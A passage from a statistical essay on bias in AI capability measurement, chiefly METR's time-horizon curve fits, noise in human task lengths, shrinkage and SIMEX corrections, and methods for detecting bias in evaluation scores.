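The penalised and corrected fits performed similarly on the same test, even though some of their 50% horizons differ by up to 20%. A later section explains how a held-out test can miss such a gap.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models, leaving out a fifth of the families at a time. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 resulting measures. The exception was the score that penalises failures on tasks shorter than a model's 50% horizon and successes on longer ones, with all tasks weighted equally. This score bears most directly on the 50% horizon, so the exception matters somewhat, but the common slope did better on it under the other two weightings. Since Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data, their result confirms METR's analysis but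 is little evidence of how the method would do on other tasks.

The choice of slope matters a lot for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had the longest 50% horizon when METR did this analysis. With its own slope, its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's published figures imply that the common slope lowers this to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 36 minutes. The figures also imply slopes of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 alone and 0.84 for all models together. The two curves cross at tasks of about three and a half hours, where both predict a 68% success rate. They differ mainly in how they extend from there to the longest tasks, where there are few data.

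If Opus 4.6 really is less sensitive to task length than other models, the common slope makes its 50% horizon too low. The held-out test cannot rule this out, because it averages over all models. But there is reason to doubt that the model's shallow slope describes its performance on long tasks.

### Failures on very short tasks

METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

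The cause is that the log-likelihood heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success. The common-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 99.5% on a one-minute task. Failing such a task lowers the log-likelihood by 5.2, compared with 0.7 for failing a task at the 50% horizon. With the model's own shallower slope, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 98%, and a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 3.9. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are few long tasks to counteract this effect.

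Models sometimes fail easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with how well they handle tasks that take a day. Removing the penalty left this second cause of flattening in place, so the fit is still likely to be too flat for Opus 4.6. METR says that this biases 50% horizons up and 80% horizons down. The problem seems limited to models near the top of the suite's range, because changing the short tasks in this way substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Dropping the 66 shortest tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that matter are probably on tasks of a few minutes.

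When models share a slope, an extra success can hardly lower a model's horizon, h. If the slope is fixed, the fit sets h to match the model's average success rate, so an extra success always raises h. An extra success could lower h only by changing the slope, and one model's results can change it only slightly when about 20 models share it.

The suite's long tasks can also distort the horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down across the shorter tasks too. There were only 14 tasks between one and four hours by the critique's count, so the 60% is uncertain by about plus or minus 15 points. Even so, a reader who took the horizon literally would expect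 the model to fail more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks, and the results suggest that it doesn't.

### Other curves

METR tried about a dozen other ways to fit the same results. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so no prediction reaches 100%. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the usual S-shaped curve. A third minimises squared error instead of maximising the log-likelihood, so it penalises confident mistakes less. Another uses a Weibull curve from survival analysis, modelling failure on a task the way that field models death. METR also tried smoothing methods that don't assume a particular formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

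For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Compared with the standard fit, most alternatives give recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many give longer 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The table shows four of the methods. Every value except the first 50% horizon is approximate because it was calculated back from rounded figures.

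| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope, no penalty | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Own slope, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Common slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min |

Allowing for a failure rate of one in 200 makes surprisingly little difference. The slope still has to fit the remaining failures, and Opus 4.6 may fail easy tasks more often than one time in 200. Most versions with separate slopes scored about as well on the held-out test as the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods, so the data don't help much in choosing among them.

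All the S-shaped curves assume that the log-odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption by fitting one flexible curve, shared by all models, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Two versions of this curve beat the common-slope line on all 12 measures. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is why it saw no gain. Their explanation fits the result for slopes, where using data from other models also helped.

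The bend changes the estimated horizon most for six models that METR placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the bent and straight curves nearly coincide. The bend therefore affects the older part of METR's chart, while the slope matters most for the newest models. The bend also means that equal steps on the chart differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

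### How the error bars compare

These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty METR already reports. METR says its error bars have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and further for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two days after the correction, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and that the estimate of about 12 hours should not be taken literally.

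Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. These few tasks moved Opus 4.6's horizon twice as far as the penalty moved any recent model's.

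A bias of 20% matters even when it fits inside the interval. METR builds its intervals by redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. Before March, every refit included the penalty, so the interval was wide enough to cover the random scatter but was shifted by the bias.

The bias also matters more when a reader combines estimates for many models. Random errors only partly cancel in a trend through 20 horizons because all the models attempted the same tasks. An error that raises the estimates for strong models and lowers them for weak ones does not cancel, and it makes the trend steeper.

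### What the correction did to the trend

The correction lowered recent 50% horizons more than earlier ones, so it made measured progress slightly slower, but the effect on the long-run trend is small. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 35 months later. If their horizons are 4 minutes and 12 hours, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times, or once every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6 had lost the full 20%, its horizon before the correction would have been 15 hours and the doubling time 4.5 months, a difference of 4% that would hardly change a forecast.

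The same error changes the estimated doubling time more over short periods. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. A rise from 5 to 12 hours means the horizon doubled every 2.0 months, while a rise from 5 to 15 means it doubled every 1.6 months. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, since the penalty probably raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 too. But the bias is still a concern for anyone looking for a recent acceleration, because it is largest for the newest model.

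In its January note, METR says that the paper's most important numbers were the growth rate and the date it implied, not the exact horizon of any model. The correction supports this view for the growth rate, which it left almost unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of a different part of the method, the human times, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a forecast also depends on the starting horizon. If horizons double every four months, a starting horizon that is 25% too high makes the predicted date for reaching any given length 1.3 months too early, even if the growth rate is exactly right.

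### Longer tasks

The penalty had such a large effect on strong models because the suite was running out of tasks that they failed. METR had enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new version (METR, 2026). Most results fell inside the earlier intervals. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), that version was nearly saturated too. In May, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The page also gives six runs per task as the standard, down from eight.

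More runs would help little, and a better curve is of limited help when a model passes nearly every task. Longer tasks address the cause, because they move the turning point closer to 50%. In the example of the strong model, a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.8 raised the 50% horizon by almost 20%. If the data had fixed the curve at 55% success instead of 73%, the same slope error would have raised the horizon by less than 4%.

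METR took this route in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original, along with more open-ended work. A straight line that fits the older tasks may not fit these. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again beyond a day, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and that the usual checks on a straight line would not detect this. The human times for the new tasks are also estimates, and errors in them can move the horizon even if the curve is right.

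## Noise in the human times behind METR's tasks

METR's fit treats task lengths as exact, but they are estimates based on either a few people's times or a researcher's guess. In most of the earlier cases, evaluators biased the reported level by shrinking noisy figures. METR does not shrink the noisy lengths, but errors in them still bias the level by distorting the curve from which METR reads the horizons.

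### How noisy the lengths are

METR estimated this noise in the same March 2026 note that described the penalty. For timed attempts, it compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, meaning the average time over many such people. For guesses, it compared each guess with later timed attempts at the same task. About 80% of guesses fell within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task guessed to take 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 30.

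The noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 natural log units for one timed attempt and 1.05 for a guess. Averaging two successful attempts reduces the 0.78 to 0.55.

Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are guesses. These tasks largely determine where a strong model's success curve falls to 50%. Cotra gives the guessed times as one reason not to take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

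### How the noise moves the horizons

A task can be listed among the longest because it is long or because someone overestimated its length. The longest listed lengths are therefore too high on average, for the same reason that the highest raw score on a leaderboard is usually too high.

Suppose the true lengths follow a bell curve on the log scale, centred on one hour, with about two thirds of them between 10 minutes and 6 hours. Their standard deviation is then 1.82. If every listed length is a guess, the earlier formula for the best retained weight gives:

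w = 1.82² / (1.82² + 1.05²) = 0.75

Tasks listed at 16 hours then have a typical true length of 16^0.75, or 8 hours. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that truly take 8 hours will succeed on half of those listed at 16 hours, so its reported horizon is 16 hours. The table shows this model and two weaker ones, all with a true slope of 0.8.

| AI model | True 50% horizon | Reported 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Reported 80% horizon |
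|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 h | 16 h | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Middling | 1 h | 1 h | 11 min | 5 min |
| Weak | 7.5 min | 3.75 min | 80 s | 17 s |

Like METR's old penalty, noise in the task lengths flattens the curve and spreads the 50% horizons apart. Statisticians call the flattening attenuation.

The 80% horizons fall because listing a long task as shorter lowers the success rate at the listed length more than listing a short task as longer raises it. The strong model passes 84% of one-hour tasks. Its chance of passing a ten-hour task listed as one hour is only 46%, a loss of 38 points, while its chance of passing a six-minute task listed as one hour is 97%, a gain of 13 points. The stretched scale offsets only a small part of the net loss for the strong model, and it adds to the loss for the two weaker ones.

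In METR's real suite, unlike in the example, the noise is concentrated in the long tasks. METR found that it had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, though it lowered 80% horizons throughout.

### Shrinking the lengths

An evaluator could offset the bias by shrinking the logarithm of each length toward the average before fitting the curve. In the example, a guess of 16 hours becomes 8 hours. A measured length of 16 hours is more reliable, so it shrinks less, to 10.4 hours if it comes from one successful attempt and 12.7 hours if it comes from two. Shrinking the guesses corrects all three 50% horizons in the table. The 80% horizons remain about 17% too low, because shrinkage gives tasks the right length on average but does not remove the error in each one.

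The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of the true lengths. If two thirds of them were within a factor of 3 of one hour instead of 6, w would be 0.52 and the 16-hour guess would shrink to just over 4 hours. An evaluator can estimate the true spread by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the listed lengths, as in the James–Stein calculation.

The choice of shrinkage target also matters, because METR added long tasks on purpose rather than drawing all its tasks at random from one bell curve. For the length of a task designed to take two days, the average of other tasks designed to take two days would be a better target than the average of all tasks.

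Shrinkage also assumes that the guesser has not already allowed for uncertainty. A cautious researcher who thinks a task might take anywhere from 5 to 40 hours may write down a moderate figure. If such guesses are right on average at every listed length, their error is called Berkson error, and shrinking them would make long tasks look shorter than they are. METR could check whether the longest guesses exceed the measured times on average, using the tasks that have both.

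### Capping lengths at eight hours

METR tried a cruder correction, reducing every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

The cap does not reliably set an upper or lower limit on the bias. It shortens tasks that really take 20 hours, which can lower the horizon too much, but it doesn't correct a two-hour task listed at six hours. Some models kept horizons above 8 hours after capping, which METR takes as a sign that gross overestimates of long tasks don't explain the high figures. This is somewhat reassuring, but after capping, a horizon above 8 hours is an extrapolation beyond every task in the data.

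### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR's other check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". An evaluator can't remove the unknown errors from the lengths but can add more errors of the same kind and see what happens. The steps were:

1. Estimate the noise in each length. METR used the figures given above and treated the 66 shortest tasks, which it had timed in a different way, as exact.
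2. Multiply each length by a random factor, so that the added noise has λ times the variance of the existing noise. Do this 200 times for each value of λ, and fit the horizon each time.
3. Fit a curve to the results: horizon with added noise = original horizon × e^(aλ).
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for taking away all the original noise.

In the invented example, the strong model has a reported horizon of 16 hours. Doubling the noise variance (λ = 1) raises this to 32 hours. Each further increase of the same size doubles the horizon again, so SIMEX estimates that removing the original noise would halve it to 8 hours, which is correct. The estimate is exact here because the lengths and errors follow bell curves on the log scale. With METR's real tasks, nobody knows whether the trend continues in the same way below λ = 0.

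The table gives METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the change from each curve's unadjusted horizon in brackets. The last column omits the public tasks, which had raised this model's horizon.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slope | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Own slope, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
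| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |
| Common slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |

The common slope probably changes so little because it depends on results from all the AI models, and most of these provide information mainly about shorter tasks, whose human times are better measured. Errors in the human times for a few long tasks can flatten Opus 4.6's own curve much more easily.

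Before the adjustment, these four curves gave 50% horizons between about 8 and 12 hours. Afterwards, the horizons were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that noise in the task lengths caused much of the disagreement between the curves. It is weaker evidence that 7 hours is right, because all four adjustments use the same noise estimate and the same extrapolation.

METR warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers. When it added about as much noise as the task lengths already contain, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. The form of the noise is also uncertain. One of the smoothing methods produced no adjusted 50% horizon because some of its curves never fell to 50%. Overall, METR judges that noise may inflate the best models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything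 from 0 to 60%. It suggests raising 80% horizons by about 20%, with a plausible range of 0 to 50%.

If the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes and GPT-4's is still 4 minutes, the doubling time between them is 5.1 months instead of 4.7. A large cut in the newest model's horizon therefore lengthens the long-run doubling time by only about 10%.

### Wrong lengths and hard tasks

Tasks of the same true length also differ in difficulty for an AI. Outside researchers have fitted joint models that allow for this, but these models do not by themselves correct errors in the lengths.

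Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted one Bayesian model to all the AI models and tasks, letting each task's difficulty vary around the value implied by its length. For a randomly chosen task of a given length, Moss put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so wide variation in difficulty makes the 80% horizon very short.

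But Moss's model treats the human times as known, so errors in those times appear as differences in difficulty. In a reply to Moss, Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note, suggested that this partly explains the low figure. Barry had built another Bayesian model that separated guessed times from measured ones and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, although Barry thought some of the increase came from the choice of data.

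Estimating how often an AI will succeed on one-hour tasks requires keeping the real differences in difficulty and removing only the errors in the recorded task lengths. The AI results alone cannot separate the two. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs on a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, while the common-slope curve predicts about 60%. A one-hour task listed at eight hours would contribute to this pattern, but so would a real eight-hour task that happens to suit the AI.

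Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates each task's difficulty from the AI results, but it still needs the human times to express ability in hours, and they assume those times are accurate. If the listed times for the long tasks are too high, the model's flexible curve will also be too flat at that end, and the estimated horizons of the strongest AI models will be too long.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a METR curve can have a slope of 1 or less even if the AI's risk of failure per minute of human time is constant within every task, as long as the risk differs between tasks. The slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 therefore does not show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

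### Counting the people who failed

METR calculates measured lengths from successful attempts only. When ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts in a reanalysis of 29 November 2026, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours. The task's listed length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 3 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 6 hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 4.2 hours. The task is then at least 40% longer than listed, and an AI that solves it should get credit for a longer task.

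This correction moves horizons in the opposite direction from SIMEX because it deals with a different error. SIMEX assumes that a listed length is as likely to be twice the true length as half of it, and such errors flatten the curve. Leaving out failed attempts makes lengths too short, and if every length is too short by the same proportion, so is every horizon. SIMEX cannot detect this bias because the noise it adds is as likely to lengthen a task as to shorten it.

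Both corrections could be right. If they multiply and the 28 to 47% increase applies to Opus 4.6, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.6 and then rises to between 10 and 11. How much weight to give failed attempts also depends on what a task's length should measure. Someone who gave up might have finished an hour later, or never. METR's figure describes people who can do the task, which is a reasonable standard, but they are faster than the average professional METR hires.

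ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times makes the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The increase is probably small because METR's intervals already account for the choice of tasks, and each resampled task brings its own error. Widening the intervals by drawing random task lengths around the listed ones adds noise a second time, as in the simulation step of SIMEX, and increases the bias by pushing the strongest models' horizons up further. Shrinking the lengths first would avoid this.

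The doubling time always moved by less than 10%, even though a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the task lengths double, all the horizons double too, and the doubling time stays the same.

That protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster than a typical professional would. If this made the tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon look half as long as they should, while the lengths near GPT-4's horizon were right, there would have been one more doubling between the two models than METR's figures show, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 4.7. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

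## When the data alone can show that a reported score is biased

ErnestScribbler could not test for that error without more data from METR. Other biases show up in the evaluation results themselves, and the simplest check needs only the smoothed score and the raw one. If the raw score is unbiased, it averages out to the true score over repeated evaluations, so:

average of (smoothed − raw) = average of smoothed − true score = bias

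A single evaluation gives a single gap between the two scores. That gap is an unbiased estimate of the bias, but a noisy one.

### One score and many scores

Suppose an evaluator shrinks a raw score y toward a fixed target μ with retained weight w. Then:

smoothed − raw = −(1 − w)(y − μ)

With a true score of θ, the gap averages −(1 − w)(θ − μ), which is the bias, and its standard error is (1 − w)σ. Dividing the size of the bias by that standard error gives:

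|θ − μ| / σ

The shrinkage weight cancels, so however strongly the evaluator shrinks, the data can show the bias only if the raw score already differs clearly from the target. The table uses the earlier example of the model with a predicted score of 70% and a true score of 50% on drug doses. Its last column gives the chance that the gap is significant at the 5% level.

| Items on the subject | Bias in points | Bias in standard errors of the gap | Chance of detecting it |
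|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 50 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 87% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 8.7 | almost 100% |

A sensible method shrinks scores most when they are noisiest, so large biases are harder to detect than small ones. The evaluator also cannot keep the benefit of shrinkage and subtract the estimated bias afterwards, because that estimate is the gap between the smoothed and raw scores, and subtracting it just gives back the raw score.

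The noise in the gaps averages out over many scores. If m scores are all d points above their targets, or all d points below, and their noise is independent, the ratio becomes √m × d/σ. Across nine ten-item subjects like the one above, the bias would be 4.1 standard errors.

The mean gap between shrunken and raw scores can miss bias because errors in opposite directions cancel. If every score shrinks by the same proportion toward the observed group average, that average stays the same, so the mean gap is exactly zero even when the best models' scores come out too low and the worst models' too high. The evaluator can instead test a subset, such as the newest models, but must not choose it by raw score. If the subset were chosen for high raw scores, the gap would be negative even if shrinkage were only correcting the winner's curse.

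Models tested on the same items also share some noise. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging nine gaps raises the ratio by a factor of 1.3 instead of 3.

### A hundred tasks with eight runs each

Add-one smoothing turns a true average of 90% into about 82% when each task has eight runs. If the agent's success rate is 90% on every one of 100 tasks, the raw average has a standard error of 1.06 points. The gap between the raw and smoothed averages is a fifth of the raw average's distance from 50%, so its standard error is also a fifth as large, or 0.21 points. The 8-point bias is therefore 38 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.8 for a single task.

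The relevant standard error for judging bias is that of the gap between the smoothed and raw scores. Suppose the agent always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other ten, and the evaluator wants to know how it would do on new tasks of the same kind. The raw score has a standard error of 3 points, and the 8-point gap is only 2.7 times that. But both scores depend on the same random choice of tasks, so most of the resulting variation cancels in the gap. The gap's own standard error is 0.6 points, which puts the bias at 13 standard errors.

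### Estimating the whole error

A visible bias can still be worth accepting if the variance falls by enough. To decide, the evaluator needs the mean squared error, which depends on the unknown true score. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to estimate it from the same data. For one score with a fixed target and weight, Stein's unbiased risk estimate is:

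estimated mean squared error = σ²(2w − 1) + (1 − w)²(y − μ)²

The true mean squared error is w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ − μ)². Noise makes the observed squared distance (y − μ)² too large by σ² on average, so (y − μ)² − σ² is an unbiased estimate of (θ − μ)². Putting that into the formula gives:

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(y − μ)² − (1 − w)²σ²

The two σ² terms combine, because w² − (1 − w)² = 2w − 1.

For a single score, the estimate of mean squared error is too noisy to be much use. With σ = 5 points and w = 0.5, it equals (y − μ)²/4. A model whose true score is 10 points above the target then has a mean squared error of 31 after shrinkage, compared with 25 for its raw score. The estimate is 6 if the raw score is one standard error too low and 56 if it is one standard error too high. With w below 0.5, the estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error.

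It works much better over many scores. For the 18 baseball players, the formula with an estimated target is 18σ² − 15²σ⁴/S. With the earlier figures of σ² = .00433 and S = .0824, this gives a total squared error of .0267, or a typical error of .039 per player. The actual typical error over the rest of the season was .034. The prediction requires only the first 45 at-bats, but it estimates the total error across players, so it could not have revealed the problem with Clemente's estimate.

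Stein's method requires the evaluator to know how large the noise is. Suppose σ is 5 points, but an evaluator who treats runs as independent coin flips estimates it at 3. Stein's method then counts the missing 16 squared points of noise (25 − 9) as squared distance from the target. With w = 0.5, this adds 4 to the estimated squared bias, so an unbiased method appears to be off by 2 points. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) uses a version for scores with unequal or correlated noise, which needs the variance of every score and the covariance of every pair.

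For a fixed target and weight, the noise does not have to follow a bell curve. Normality matters when the smoothing rule itself depends on the data. Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, propose a method for rules that are too complicated to differentiate, as Stein's general formula requires. The evaluator draws random noise with variance σ² and makes two altered copies of the scores:

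first copy = scores + √α × noise

second copy = scores − noise / √α

The added noise has a covariance of −σ² between the copies, which cancels the σ² they share from the original data, so the copies are independent if the noise is normal. The evaluator smooths the first copy, checks the result against the second, and averages over many draws. The resulting estimate is unbiased for a slightly noisier evaluation (10% more noise variance if α = 0.1). Like SIMEX, the method adds noise on purpose and depends on a correct value of σ.

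If the evaluator tries many weights and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, that estimate is too low on average, an example of the winner's curse. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) shows that when all scores share one weight, the estimate understates the total squared error by at most 4σ² on average. This could be 22% of the raw scores' total error for 18 scores, but it is under half a percent for 1,000.

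Choosing separately for each score whether to keep the raw value or replace it with the target is much riskier. Tibshirani and Rosset cite a calculation of this case by the statistician Leo Breiman. If every true score equals the target, the understatement is about 0.84σ² per score, and adding more scores does not reduce it.

### What repeated runs reveal

Evaluators usually estimate the noise by running each item several times. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) works out how much such data can reveal about the distribution of success rates across items. With n pass-or-fail runs per item, the results depend only on the first n moments of that distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is an item's success rate. Adding more items reveals nothing about the higher moments.

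One run per item gives only the mean score. A raw score of 70% could come from a model that solves every item 70% of the time, or from one that always solves 70% of the items and never solves the rest. The two cases produce the same data, but when shrinking each item's result toward the average, the best weight on the item's own result is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Two runs also give the spread, because the chance of passing an item twice is p². In the example from the start, where the model solves half of the items 90% of the time and half 50% of the time, it passes 53% of the items twice. If every item had a success rate of 70%, it would pass only 49% twice. The difference, 0.04, is the item variance, and the rest of the calculation is:

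run variance = average of p − average of p² = 0.70 − 0.53 = 0.17

w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.17/2) = 0.32

This weight gives the smallest expected squared error of any rule that shrinks every item by the same fraction, but it's only an estimate. With 200 items, the standard error of the item variance is about 0.016, and shifting the variance by that much in either direction changes w to 0.2 or 0.4.

With more than two runs, the evaluator should estimate p² for each item as X(X − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where X is the number of passes in n runs. This estimate is unbiased, whereas squaring the raw success rate gives a value that is too large on average because of noise. For six passes in eight runs, the unbiased estimate is 0.54, while squaring 6/8 gives 0.56.

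The higher moments can matter a great deal. Suppose Agent A solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Agent B never solves 18% of the tasks, always solves another 18%, and solves each of the remaining tasks 50% of the time. Both agents average 50%, and their expected results are identical with up to three runs per task.

| Share of tasks passed on every run | Agent A | Agent B |
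|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 50% | 50% |
| 2 runs | 34% | 34% |
| 3 runs | 26% | 26% |
| 4 runs | 21% | 22% |
| 8 runs | 8% | 18% |

Estimating how many tasks the agent can't do therefore requires more than three runs per task. Even eight runs are not always enough to recover the distribution. Tian and colleagues prove that with n runs per task, any method will in some cases produce an estimated distribution that is off by more than 1/(4n) on average, however many tasks the benchmark has. With eight runs, that is about 3 points.

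### Held-out runs and held-out items

Instead of calculating the error from a formula, an evaluator can set some results aside and see how well the smoothed scores predict them. Oliveira and colleagues give the relation behind this:

average squared gap to a held-out score = mean squared error + variance of the held-out score

The last term is the same for every smoothing method, so the evaluator can compare methods without knowing the noise. The average signed gap estimates the bias directly.

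Holding out runs changes the method under test, because the smoother has fewer runs to use. If the evaluator applies add-one smoothing to four of the eight runs and checks the result against the other four, the score of an agent with a true average of 90% appears to have a bias of −13 points. The eight-run score has a bias of only −8 points, and leaving out one run at a time gives a much closer estimate of −8.9.

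Held-out runs test only for noise between runs, since they use the same items. In Wang's example, two models have each memorised a random half of a 100-question test and can answer nothing else. By luck, one has memorised five more questions than the other. It keeps its lead on every new run, but both models would score zero on new questions. Evaluators who want to describe a wider population of items must also hold out items, keeping closely related ones together, as METR did when it left out one family of tasks at a time.

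METR's test could not distinguish the penalised fit from the corrected one, although some of the horizons they gave differed by up to 20%. The strong model in the earlier example shows how this can happen. Its success rate on 3-hour tasks is 73%, and the two columns show the curve's predictions with the correct slope and with a flatter one.

| Task length | Slope 0.8, horizon 10.5 h | Slope 0.7, horizon 12.5 h |
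|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| 30 minutes | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| 3 hours | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 10 hours | 50.9% | 53.9% |
| 24 hours | 34.0% | 38.8% |

The horizons differ by almost 20%, but the predictions for 10-hour tasks differ by 3 percentage points. Using the wrong curve on those tasks raises the expected squared error of a prediction from 0.2500 to 0.2509. The evaluator would need about 4,400 independent results on 10-hour tasks for that increase to reach two standard errors. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

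Squared error is also an inefficient test for bias because it ignores the direction of the errors. Comparing the average success rate on 10-hour tasks with the average prediction would take about 1,100 results, a quarter as many as squared error needs. METR had far fewer, so in this case how a penalty works is better evidence of bias than the held-out results are.

### Planting a known effect

An evaluator who suspects that a fitting procedure is biased can test it on simulated data with a known answer. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It examines whether language models released since September 2024 have improved more on hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict, using results for 66 models on 1,055 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

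Meng and colleagues estimate each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then hold it fixed and test for extra success on the hard ones. Errors in the estimated abilities carry over into the second step and can bias the result. To measure this bias, they simulated passes and failures using the problem difficulties from the real fit, the real number of attempts for each model and problem, and an added effect of a chosen size for the newer models. They repeated the simulation 200 times for each setting, running the whole procedure each time. The effects are in log-odds.

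| Planted effect | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, weighted by number of attempts | +0.07 | +0.26 | +0.50 | +0.73 |
| Average estimate, equal weights | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.09 | +0.07 |

The weighted procedure is close to correct. Its average estimate is about 0.08 too high when the planted effect is zero and rises by 0.94 for each unit of planted effect, so the researchers corrected for both errors. This lowered their estimate on the real data from 0.45 to 0.40. An effect of 0.40 is enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%.

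Equal weighting fails because most older models had ten attempts per problem and most newer ones had only one. On the real data it gave −0.05. Meng and colleagues at first took this as evidence against the effect, until the simulation showed that equal weighting gives about the same figure when the true effect is 0.45.

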